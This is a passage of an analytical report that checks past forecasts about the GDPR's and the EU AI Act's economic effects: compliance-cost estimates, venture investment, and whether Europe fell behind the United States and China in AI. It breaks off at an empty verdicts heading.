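Most firms spend little on data, however. Data made up 23% of the combined cost of data and computing, which is a small part of what a firm spends. That combined cost rose by 3.9%, while total production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across all EU firms in the industries covered, the increase comes to €18.1 billion a year, which is a lot of money but hardly a decisive handicap for the average firm. The estimate leaves out multinationals and any effect on innovation, and a start-up whose entire product is a model trained on personal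 data would be nothing like the average firm.

The fall in data storage was also one of the GDPR's aims. A retailer that deleted ten-year-old customer records because of the law may have lost nothing of value.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared firms around the world by their exposure to EU markets, before and after 2018. It found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall, so the damage came from higher costs rather than lost customers. Frey and Presidente's earlier column, *The GDPR effect*, had reported declines of 8% in profits and 2% in sales across all exposed companies. The two profit figures cover different groups of firms, so they do not show how much the estimate itself changed.

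The GDPR's burden depends on where a company's customers are, so an American firm selling to Europeans bears it too. That supports the Commission's claim of a level playing field in the legal sense. But European firms usually depend more on European customers and are often smaller. Frey told Tech Monitor that the GDPR had benefited bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones.

Johnson (2023) reviewed the literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and concluded that economists had "largely—though not universally" documented harms to firms. Demirer and colleagues list some exceptions. One team found no short-term effect on the connections between internet networks, and two others found that the average value of data for advertising rose and that ad targeting improved. Johnson also warns that the law changed what researchers can observe. When visitors refuse tracking,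 a website's records show less traffic even if just as many people visit.

### What this says about AI

None of these studies measured AI, but data-heavy start-ups and cloud computing overlap with it, so the results somewhat support Chivot and Castro's forecasts. However, the venture data end in 2019 and the cloud data in 2021, before chatbots changed the industry. The studies also did not test Chivot and Castro's most specific prediction, that firms would abandon neural networks they could not explain, or the assumption that plentiful personal data decides who leads in AI.

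The size of the effects weakens the claim of a structural disadvantage. According to figures that Jia and colleagues cite, venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. If the GDPR had cut European investment by 26% throughout that decade, the EU figure without the law would have been about 0.27%, still well under half the American one. This assumption favors the critics, because the law applied for only part of the decade. The EU had also produced only 11 venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, compared with 137 in the United States. Someone who predicted in 2019 that Europe would trail in AI because it lacked large investors would have had at least as good an argument as the GDPR's critics.

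However, the measured effects come from a law that companies often ignored. Johnson and colleagues note that regulators issued no fines in the web-vendor industry until the end of 2020, and that many sites loaded tracking cookies before visitors had consented. Chivot and Castro assumed that firms would have to follow the law as written. Strict compliance might have cost considerably more and protected privacy better.

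### The value of privacy

Defenders of the GDPR object that these studies count its costs but leave out its benefits to people. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their figures omit the benefits of privacy, and Frey and Presidente did not try to measure them either. Data protection is also a fundamental right in the EU, and people don't generally expect the economic benefits of such rights, including the right to a fair trial, to cover their costs.

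Economists have found some privacy benefits. According to the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the app study also showed that European apps became less intrusive. Johnson also reports "some objective privacy improvements". These benefits are hard to value in money because people say they value privacy highly but give it up for small conveniences, and because many harms, such as a leak of medical records, are rare and severe.

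Jia and colleagues give the GDPR's defenders a better argument than the Commission did. If strict privacy rules drive investors to countries with lax ones, countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to stay lax even when everyone would be better off if all were strict. On this view, lost investment is a reason for other countries to adopt similar rules, and not necessarily for Europe to weaken its own.

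This objection is a good reason not to infer from the studies that the GDPR was a mistake. It does not make the Commission's forecasts correct, because the Commission told businesses that the law would encourage innovation, not that privacy was worth a loss of investment.

### The verdicts

The critics' claim about start-ups scores well, but it shows little foresight, because Chivot and Castro were repeating early results from the research that later confirmed it. Their figure of up to 30,000 lost jobs cannot be scored, because it was only an upper limit. The evidence on AI is indirect. It supports the critics' conclusion but does not establish it, and it weighs against the Commission's claim that the law encourages new technology.

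| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GDPR will make firms limit their use of data and raise their costs | Chivot and Castro, May 2019 | Reading of the legal text | EU firms stored 26% less data relative to American ones, and data costs rose by an estimated 22% | Right |
| It will inhibit AI and put EU firms at a disadvantage | Wallace and Castro, March 2018; Chivot and Castro, May 2019 | Reading of the legal text | Data-related investment and computing fell relative to the United States, but no study isolated AI | Right in direction only |
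| It hurts European start-ups | Chivot and Castro, June 2019 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Venture deals fell relative to the United States and the rest of the world, at least until 2019 | Right |
| It hurts small firms and leaves the tech giants untouched | The Star, July 2019 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Google and Facebook gained on smaller vendors, but outside advertising the rise in concentration faded within months | Right in direction only |
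| It encourages new technologies, including AI | European Commission, July 2019 | Reading of the legal text | Privacy tools spread, but deals for data-related ventures fell by about 31% relative to the United States | Wrong |
| It creates a level playing field with foreign companies | European Commission, June 2020 | Reading of the legal text | The same rules bind both, but the burden is not equal; the verdict depends on which was meant | Cannot be scored |
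| Compliance will create trust between businesses and consumers | European Commission, June 2020 | Official target stated as a forecast | The Commission named no measure of trust and no date | Cannot be scored |

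## Were the forecasts of the AI Act's compliance costs right?

Economists can't yet measure the AI Act's effect on firms, as they could with the GDPR, because no company has had to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The debate about cost is still mostly about estimates from 2021, and nearly all of those, whether alarming or reassuring, are based on a single set of calculations.

### The study behind the numbers

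Before proposing the Act, the European Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate what the rules would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) based their estimate on an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create and estimated the minutes each would take. The tasks came to about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. With €5,000 for security testing, €500 for extra data and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, the total was €29,277, or 17.2% of the development cost.

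The estimate of €29,277 per system is rough. Most of the experts at a workshop on the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and doubling it would raise the total to about €40,000. Renda and colleagues also left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, because these vary widely between firms. But the estimate also assumes a company does none of the required work already, so it overstates the cost for companies that do some. To correct for this, they deducted a share for existing practice that grew to 36% by 2025, leaving €18,629 per system. That deduction is also rough, because they inferred how prepared each industry was from how much data it uses.

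To estimate the cost for the whole economy, they divided forecasts of AI investment by €170,000 to get the number of systems, then multiplied that number by the compliance cost per system. Assuming that 10% of systems would be high-risk, they estimated that compliance would cost the EU between €347 million and €726 million in 2025, depending on the market forecast.

### Where the €31 billion came from

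Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in July 2021, forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025.

Readers can reproduce the €31 billion figure from the tables of Renda and colleagues. In the higher of their two market forecasts, EU investment in AI totals €182.0 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. This would be the cost if every AI system in Europe, including spam filters, had to meet the high-risk requirements and no company already met any of them.

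CEPS objected on both counts that September. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) said that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS had assumed to be a tenth of the total, and applied in full only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. A company that wants to sell its software already has to check that the software is accurate, for example. The table shows how much each correction matters.

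| Assumption | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| 35% of systems, no existing practice | €11.0 billion |
| 10% of systems, no existing practice | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of systems, existing practice deducted | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the lower market forecast | €1.0 billion |

When the Commission complained about the forecast, Mueller told Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed to the high-risk rules and that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary. 35% of the headline €31.3 billion is €11 billion, so even on Mueller's view of the law's reach, the headline figure was nearly three times too high. The total also includes €2.7 billion for 2021, when the Act was only a proposal.

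Others made the same mistake, including DataGuidance, a legal information service, whose headline about the study put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs.

The forecast that investment would fall by almost 20% also has a problem, because a 17% surcharge would not by itself cause a fall that large. If a company has a fixed budget and the surcharge applies to everything it builds, it can afford to build about 15% less. If only a tenth of its spending carries the surcharge, it can afford about 1.7% less. The fall would be bigger if companies dropped projects instead of paying for compliance, as Mueller feared, but then they wouldn't pay to make those projects compliant. The €31 billion estimate is based on investment growing as if nothing had deterred it.

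### The small firm's €400,000

Mueller also warned that a small business with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits. Most of this was for a quality management system, the written procedures a company follows to design, test and correct its products. Renda and colleagues had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,050 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The higher setup figure plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,450.

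So the €400,000 is the most expensive set-up plus one year's upkeep. The 40% figure assumes a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin, which earns €1 million. In the second year, that firm would pay only the upkeep, or about 7% of its profits. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the estimate came from an expert on medical devices who had described a company of 100 people, twice the size of a "small" one. Although the press release referred to firms that deploy a high-risk system, the duty to have a quality system falls on providers, so the supermarket chain with the hiring tool would not need one.

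Even so, Mueller had a better case here than on the €31 billion. The Act does require every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality system, and the Commission left the cost of setting one up out of its own estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said counting that cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality system. That is plausible for a maker of heart monitors but much less so for a start-up that sells software for ranking CVs. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) pointed out in *More Than Meets The AI* that firms that do not exist yet have no quality system. Renda and colleagues themselves had warned that the upfront cost could keep small companies out of the market.

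Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, soon repeated the 40% figure and described €10 million as the turnover of the average European small or medium-sized firm. The real average is far lower. The Commission's impact assessment puts the value such a firm adds in a year at €174,000, so a cost of €400,000 would be more than double that. Such a firm would not build the product unless it could buy or share a quality system for much less.

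### How the Commission reached a lower figure

The European Commission started from the same €29,277 and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, mainly by removing two of the five requirements.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Did the Commission count it for suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
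| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because competent firms do this anyway |

The remaining three add up to €10,780. The Commission rounded this to €10,000 and subtracted a third for existing practice. It put the result, €6,000 to €7,000, at 4–5% of the cost of developing a system, though it is nearer 4%. Applying that percentage to €65 billion of investment in 2025, it got about €3 billion if the law covered all AI. Since it expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, it arrived at €100 million to €500 million. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) added that verification, or showing that a system complies, could cost another 2–5% of investment in high-risk AI.

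Excluding the cost of human oversight makes sense in a count of suppliers' costs, but users still have to pay it. The Commission mentioned a figure of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user but left it out of the total. For a hiring tool with 50 corporate customers, that could be €250,000 to €400,000 a year, far more than the supplier's share. The deduction for robustness is also generous, because a company may well test its tool on typical CVs without hiring anyone to attack it.

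The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments before publication, rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020. It approved the second draft in March 2021, but wrote in its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) that the draft "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels". The board asked for an explanation of where and why the figures departed from the supporting study.

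In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised both sides that year. They noted that the Commission had left out some cost categories that its contractors had included, so readers need to treat the impact assessment and the contractors' study as separate sources. Mueller had missed this and attributed the contractors' figures to the Commission.

The forecasters all used the same evidence but reached different totals because they disagreed over which systems and tasks to count.

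### How many systems are high-risk?

In the ITIF article, Mueller correctly said that the dispute was essentially about what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. The five-year cost before deductions is €1.6 billion if the share is 5% and €11 billion if it is 35%.

Neither the European Commission nor Mueller had counted the high-risk uses. The Commission reasoned that these should make up no more than 5% to 15% of AI uses because the Act was designed to make them exceptional, but it admitted that lawmakers had not yet settled the list. Renda and colleagues wrote that the actual proportion was unknown. Mueller got 35% by adding up the economic value of whole sectors such as education, health and finance. However, the Act lists particular uses within sectors, such as marking exams, so a university's software for heating its lecture halls isn't high-risk.

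Barczentewicz and Mueller's stronger argument was that the draft defined AI so broadly that it covered ordinary software. A spreadsheet macro that checks whether a child lives in a school's catchment area would have counted as high-risk AI, because it uses logic and affects admission to a school. They read the draft correctly, but lawmakers removed much of this problem before adopting the Act. Its preamble now excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, and Article 6 exempts many systems that perform narrow procedural tasks.

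In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, classified 106 business AI systems using draft versions of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%. The true share in that sample was therefore between 18% and 58%. The sample was not random, and later exemptions probably settled some of the unclear cases, but the Commission's upper limit of 15% for high-risk systems still looks low. A better count won't be possible until providers enter their Annex III systems in the EU database.

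### What companies have paid so far

Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, just after Mueller's five-year forecast period ended, and the Digital Omnibus then postponed them. On either timetable, companies' only costs from these duties within that period would have been for early preparation.

Some companies did prepare. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that had invested "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy", and a small legal technology firm facing about a thousand pages of regulatory material. The 2021 study left out consultancy costs. But these examples come from an industry association that wanted lighter rules, and they can't be used to estimate a total cost.

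KIBV also cites the Commission's projected savings of about €5 billion by 2029 as a sign of how large the problem is. Those savings come from the entire digital package, including changes to cookie banners and cyber incident reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts them at about €1.34 billion a year for all the laws together, so they are weak evidence of the AI Act's costs. The €31 billion figure was also calculated for a broad category and then used to describe a narrower one.

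Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, repeated the old forecast's 20% and 40% figures five years later in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. She put the initial cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure comes from the 2021 study. The higher one adds together a German estimate of €300,000 in annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, so it mixes one-off and yearly costs, as Mueller's €400,000 did.

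Bonefeld-Dahl also says DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. The same figure is the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, and DIGITALEUROPE may have taken it from there.

Her best evidence is a manufacturer that abandoned a product after looking at what the AI Act would require. Its machines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety barriers, so it had developed a camera that could tell animals from people. If many companies abandoned products like this, compliance spending would stay low even though the Act's real cost was high, and scoring the forecasts on spending alone would wrongly favour the Commission. ITIF said in 2021 that its figure excluded such losses. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* similarly says that the EU study counted compliance costs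 but ignored wider effects, including any gain in consumers' trust. One example does not show how common the problem is, and the manufacturer may have had other reasons for abandoning the camera.

### The Commission's newer estimates

The Commission now seems to expect higher costs than it did in 2021. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for each high-risk system already covered by product-safety rules, and more for those that are not. In 2021 the Commission expected a total of €9,000 to €14,500, made up of €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The newer range is nearly three times as high at both ends, and it includes the €29,277 that the Commission's contractors originally calculated. However, the newer range comes from a second-hand press report, and the two estimates may not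 cover the same tasks.

Simplified documentation under the Omnibus should save smaller companies €225 million a year, according to eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155b in savings*. That is nearly half of the €500 million the Commission gave in 2021 as its upper estimate of compliance costs for companies of every size. This also suggests that the original estimate was too low or that the number of systems had grown a lot.

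The 2021 estimates also relied on harmonised standards. The European Commission expected these within three to four years, but they were still missing when it proposed the delay, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). The Commission wrote in 2025 that applying the rules on the original schedule risked being infeasible or "extremely costly", which suggests a cost well above the earlier estimate of €7,000 per system.

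### How official cost estimates usually turn out

Researchers have compared official estimates with later costs for other kinds of rules. In the best-known comparison, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson looked at 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The estimates of total cost were too high for 14 of the rules and too low for three.

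The details don't support discounting every warning about cost. The American environmental and workplace agencies' estimates of cost per unit, such as the cost of cleaning up one factory, were often about right, and when they were wrong they were too low about as often as too high. The agencies overestimated total costs largely because less changed than they expected, either because they had the starting point wrong or because companies did not fully comply. Where unit costs fell below the estimate, new technology was often the reason.

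Mueller's forecast went wrong in a similar place. Its estimate of the cost per system was defensible, but its estimate of the number of systems wasn't. The Commission's forecast may instead turn out to be weak on the cost per system. The comparison is limited because a "suitable level of accuracy" has no price, unlike a filter on a chimney. Low spending also doesn't show that a law is cheap if companies haven't fully complied with it.

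The GDPR is a closer precedent, and it reflects worse on the Commission. Axel Voss points out that its impact assessment quantified companies' savings from having one law instead of many, but not their compliance costs. Demirer and colleagues later estimated those costs at €18.1 billion a year. The Commission's assessment of the AI Act cites a survey in which 40% of smaller firms had spent more than €10,000 on the GDPR in its first year, and 16% had spent more than €50,000.

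### The verdicts

Mueller and the Commission both forecast total costs for a year in which the duties did not apply, so both totals were wrong. If the Act had started on the study's timetable, Mueller's total would still have been far too high, while the Commission's might have been too low. Forecasts of the compliance cost for a single system can't be scored until companies have to comply, and the Commission does not plan to evaluate the Act until 2029.

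| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act will cost €31 billion over five years | Mueller, July 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | No high-risk duties applied in that time, and the sum treated all AI as high-risk | Wrong |
| It will reduce AI investment by almost 20% | Mueller, July 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | The duties that were supposed to deter investors have not started | Not yet due |
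| A small firm with one high-risk product will pay up to €400,000 | Mueller, July 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | The figure is only an upper limit | Cannot be scored |
| Compliance will cost €100 million to €500 million in 2025 | European Commission, April 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | No high-risk duties applied in 2025 | Wrong |
| Compliance will cost suppliers €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system | European Commission, April 2021 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | A newer estimate is reportedly several times higher, but no company has had to comply | Not yet due |
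| No more than 5% to 15% of AI systems will be high-risk | European Commission, April 2021 | Reading of the legal text | One sample suggested at least 18%; registration has not started | Not yet due |

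## Did Europe fall behind in building AI?

Critics worried about compliance costs mainly because they expected Europe to end up using American and Chinese AI. That outcome is easier to check than the costs, because investments, new models and researchers' moves leave public records.

### The forecasts of decline

In the 2019 article, Castro argued that Europe had no lead in AI ethics. As evidence, Castro cited the main 2018 conference on fairness in machine learning, where only 5% of authors were European and 85% were American, although it was held in Stockholm. Castro also warned that talk of ethics might become a "smoke screen" for rules or import barriers that would stall development.

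Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in June 2021, Razis (2021) called the proposed law a "high-stakes gamble" and predicted that strict rules "will only stifle Europe's digital transformation, investment, and long-term economic relevancy". Razis also misapplied the 17% compliance figure in the same way Mueller did a month later.

Others warned that talented people would leave. In April 2018, slightly before the period covered here, the Commission argued that Europe needed far more AI investment to avoid losing its best researchers, according to Silicon UK's *EU Calls For €20bn Artificial Intelligence Cash Injection*. This was part of the case for the EU's main investment target. Later warnings were about the effects of the AI Act. In a late 2022 survey of just over 100 European AI start-ups, organised by the German initiative appliedAI and its partners, about one in six said they were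 considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU.

### The €20 billion plan

The Commission planned to catch up by increasing investment. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024), the target was €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018–2020, then €20 billion every year for the next decade.

Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated that the EU invested between €7.9 billion and €9 billion in AI in 2019, 39% more than the year before (Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski, 2021, *AI Watch*). They projected €22.4 billion by 2025 if "a similar level of growth" continued. They apparently assumed investment would rise by the same number of euros each year, since 39% annual growth would have produced about €60 billion. The projection was too low at first, as it implied about €11 billion for 2020, and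 researchers at the Centre later put that year's investment at €12.7 billion to €16 billion (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022, *AI Watch*).

These estimates add up to roughly €26 billion to €31 billion for 2018–2020, well above the first target. But the researchers used a very broad definition that included skills, data, product design and changes to how companies organise themselves. Research and development made up only 10% of the 2019 total, and most of the money went on labour and skills. A bank's spending on teaching its analysts to use machine learning could count towards the target, even if it produced no new AI models.

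The European Court of Auditors concluded that the targets were too vague and that the Commission had not updated them. The Commission nearly met its goal of contributing €1.5 billion itself in 2018–2020, but it fell €600 million short of its €2 billion goal for 2021–22 because the EU adopted its main research programme late, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*.

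### Private investment

Private investment in AI companies is a narrower measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, counts venture capital and similar funding for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The table combines its figures with those from earlier editions and the Commission's figures for 2016. "Europe" includes the United Kingdom throughout.

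| Year | United States | Europe | China | US total as a multiple of Europe's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | €18bn | €2.4–3.2bn | – | 6–7 |
| 2022 | $47bn | $11bn | $13bn | 4 |
| 2023 | $67bn | $11bn | $8bn | 6 |
| 2024 | $110bn | $19.5bn | $9.4bn | 6 |
| 2025 | $285.9bn | $20.9bn | $12.4bn | 14 |

The sources and methods differ, so small changes in the last column mean little. In relative terms, Europe was about as far behind the United States in 2024 as in 2016. The gap widened in 2025, when American investment grew by 160% and European investment by 7%. A few very large deals account for much of the American growth. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round was nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year.

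EU venture investment in AI had trailed that of the United States and China since 2015, and the overall investment gap with the United States doubled between 2018 and 2020 to more than €10 billion, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *European Court of Auditors warns EU risks losing the AI race* (2024).

Europe compares better with China, having received more private funding in 2025. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) puts the EU ahead of China even without Britain. But private funding excludes much of what China spends. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private funding also excludes what large American companies spend from their own profits, and Google alone reported capital spending of more than $150 billion in 2025.

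### Models, computers and people

Europe is further behind in the models themselves. Using Epoch AI's list of notable models, Stanford HAI counted 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe. One of the two was French and the other British, so the EU had one model out of 95. Stanford HAI's 2024 index had counted 21 European models for 2023, against 15 Chinese ones. Epoch AI keeps revising its list and chooses models partly by judgment, so the drop from 21 to two may be exaggerated, but China has clearly overtaken Europe.

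The ranking is similar for computing capacity. In October 2025 Science|Business reported that the United States had 17 times the EU's AI supercomputing capacity and nine times China's. The EU has pledged €20 billion towards "gigafactories", very large clusters of AI chips. The number of data centres is a poor measure of capacity, because a data centre may be a small server room or a site that uses as much power as a city. Europe looks better by that count, with 529 data centres in Germany and 449 in China.

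The forecast of a brain drain was much less accurate. Stanford HAI reports the average number of leading AI authors and inventors who moved into and out of each country per month. In 2025, Germany had a net loss of about 2.4 people a month, Spain had a net gain of 2.6, and France was almost level. Across the eight EU countries in the data, the monthly figures add up to a net loss of about 14 people for the year, from a pool of roughly 120,000. LinkedIn's data show a small net gain for Germany. America's monthly net gain fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

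These totals don't show the exodus that people predicted. They could still hide a serious loss, because they count the founder of a leading laboratory the same as any other researcher. They also exclude students who left before publishing.

### Mistral and the other European developers

Mistral is the best argument against European decline. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the Paris company in April 2023 after working at Google DeepMind and Meta. It specialises in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round ever by a European technology company.

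Mistral's newest model, Large 4, came out as a preview on 6 October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it behind open models from four Chinese companies but ahead of all other models from outside the United States and China, including those from Europe's other developers (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that three more weeks of training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%, about level with the best Chinese open model. Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. A Mistral vice-president also called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity, but two Chinese models score higher on a cybersecurity index in a chart that Mistral published. In blind comparisons of coding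 answers, graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese rivals, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

Mistral is therefore close to the front among open models but clearly behind the best closed ones. It is also a far smaller company, with annualised revenue of about $400 million around the start of 2026, against $19 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. It trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, while xAI used more than 100 megawatts to train Grok 3 at least a year earlier. Getting this close with so little computing power is impressive, but Mistral may not be able to repeat it if rivals keep building larger clusters.

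Few other European companies still compete to build large general models. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope, shifted in 2024 towards helping companies and governments use AI. The American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI that year for about $665 million. Europe has stronger companies in narrower fields, such as Black Forest Labs in image generation and DeepL in translation.

### Did regulation cause the gap?

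In 2016, five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, American private investment in AI was already about six or seven times Europe's. None of the Act's duties applied until 2025, so they cannot explain that gap. The GDPR is a more plausible cause for the years after 2018, but the studies of venture investment found effects far too small to account for a sixfold difference.

The sudden widening in 2025 fits the critics' timing better, since the AI Act's first duties began that year. But American investment also rose relative to Britain's, from about 24 times as much in 2024 to 48 times in 2025. Britain left the EU in 2020 and has no AI Act, although it kept the GDPR in its own law. This suggests that the Act did not cause the widening.

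AI investment in Britain grew by about 30% that year, from $4.5 billion to $5.9 billion, while the total for the other European countries hardly changed. This supports the critics, though one or two large deals can produce a difference of this size. A longer comparison is evidence against them. From 2013 to 2024, British AI companies raised about 15% more than French and German ones combined, but in 2025 they raised 28% less. Mistral's €1.7 billion round in September 2025 explains part of the change, but Britain would have lost its lead even without that round.

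Dividing the 2025 investment figures by population allows a wider comparison:

| Country | Private AI investment | Per person (approximate) | Does the EU AI Act apply there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9bn | $840 | No |
| Israel | $3.6bn | $360 | No |
| Canada | $4.3bn | $100 | No |
| Belgium | $1.2bn | $100 | Yes |
| Australia | $2.5bn | $90 | No |
| Sweden | $1.0bn | $90 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | $5.9bn | $85 | No |
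| France | $4.4bn | $65 | Yes |
| Germany | $3.9bn | $45 | Yes |
| South Korea | $1.8bn | $35 | No |
| Japan | $1.1bn | $10 | No |

Countries without the AI Act do not consistently receive more AI funding per person than countries with it, which suggests that the Act is not the main obstacle. Israel receives much more, but Britain, Canada and Australia are close to Belgium and Sweden, and Japan is far below Germany. The EU received at most $15 billion, or about $33 per person. This is well below the British figure, but the EU average includes many poorer countries with small technology industries. The United States is so far ahead of nearly every other country that explaining its lead requires looking at conditions there at least as much as conditions in Europe.

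### Draghi's diagnosis

The best-known account of Europe's weakness is a September 2024 report to the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. He blamed several problems that reinforce one another, including shallow capital markets, expensive energy, a divided single market and too much regulation.

Investment data suggest that Europeans are willing to start AI companies but struggle to raise very large sums. Europe had 639 newly funded AI companies in 2025, about a third of the American number and four times China's, yet it received only 7% as much money as the United States. Draghi reported that nearly 30% of the European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Many of them moved before the AI Act existed.

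The Commission has since accepted this part of the diagnosis. It set up the Scaleup Europe Fund, worth about €5 billion, so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. The fund co-led Mistral's latest funding round, but the lead investor was Samsung, a South Korean company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

Venture capital can't be the whole explanation. South Korea had less than a tenth of Europe's private AI investment in 2025 but produced five notable models, four of them built by the industrial group LG, while Europe produced two. Europe has industrial groups that could have afforded to do the same, and weak capital markets don't explain why they didn't try.

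Electricity prices matter more as clusters grow. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times the American price. If the difference is €80 per megawatt-hour, a 10-megawatt cluster like Mistral's would cost about €7 million more to run for a year, which is small for a company that has just raised €3 billion. A one-gigawatt cluster, the scale of the largest American projects, would cost about €700 million more a year. Expensive power does little to explain why Europe was behind in 2018, but it could make catching up much harder.

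The divided single market is hard to separate from regulation. A start-up expanding from Lyon to Munich and Warsaw must deal with new languages, company laws, tax systems and authorities. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Razis had similarly pointed out in 2021 that national regulators applied the GDPR differently and that the draft AI Act would create more authorities without making them coordinate. This was one of the Chamber's better points. The Commission replied that without a common law, companies might have faced 27 different national ones.

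Draghi's report partly supports the critics, but it treats regulation as one of several causes. In September 2025 Draghi went further and called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

### Can a law deter investment before it applies?

Critics reasonably reply to the argument from timing that a law could do most of its damage before any company had to comply. Investors pay for future profits, so a fund deciding whether to back a recruitment start-up in 2022 would have considered the rules it expected in 2026. Postponing the law would not bring back the start-ups that investors had already turned down.

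There is some evidence for this. The manufacturer that abandoned its animal-detecting camera did so before the relevant duties applied, and the 2022 survey suggests that founders were thinking about the Act while lawmakers were still negotiating it. But answering a survey doesn't commit founders to anything, and those who dislike a law have a reason to say that they might leave. Moving would also achieve little for a company that kept its European customers, because the Act would still apply to it.

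The GDPR is the closest precedent, and it offers little support for this argument. The EU adopted it in 2016, which gave investors two years to react before it took effect, yet Jia and colleagues found the largest investment shortfall in the first six months after it took effect in 2018. Researchers could test the AI Act the same way, by comparing funding for European start-ups that sell hiring or credit tools with funding for those that make games, before and after April 2021, and using similar American companies as a control.

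Mistral's history also counts against a strong version of the claim. Its founders started the company two years after the Commission proposed the Act, and American investors backed it while lawmakers were adding rules for the kind of model it builds. But Mensch was concerned about those rules, and in July 2025 he joined dozens of other European executives in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years.

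Even a large deterrent effect would leave most of the gap unexplained. If expected rules had cut European investment in 2025 by the 20% that Mueller forecast, Europe would have received $26 billion without them. If the rules had cut investment by half, Europe would have received $42 billion without them, about a seventh of the American total. These averages could understate the damage, because a few companies attract most of the money in AI, and deterring the founders of one future OpenAI would matter more than deterring a hundred ordinary start-ups. That is possible, but it can't be measured because nobody can identify the companies that were never founded.

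### The verdicts

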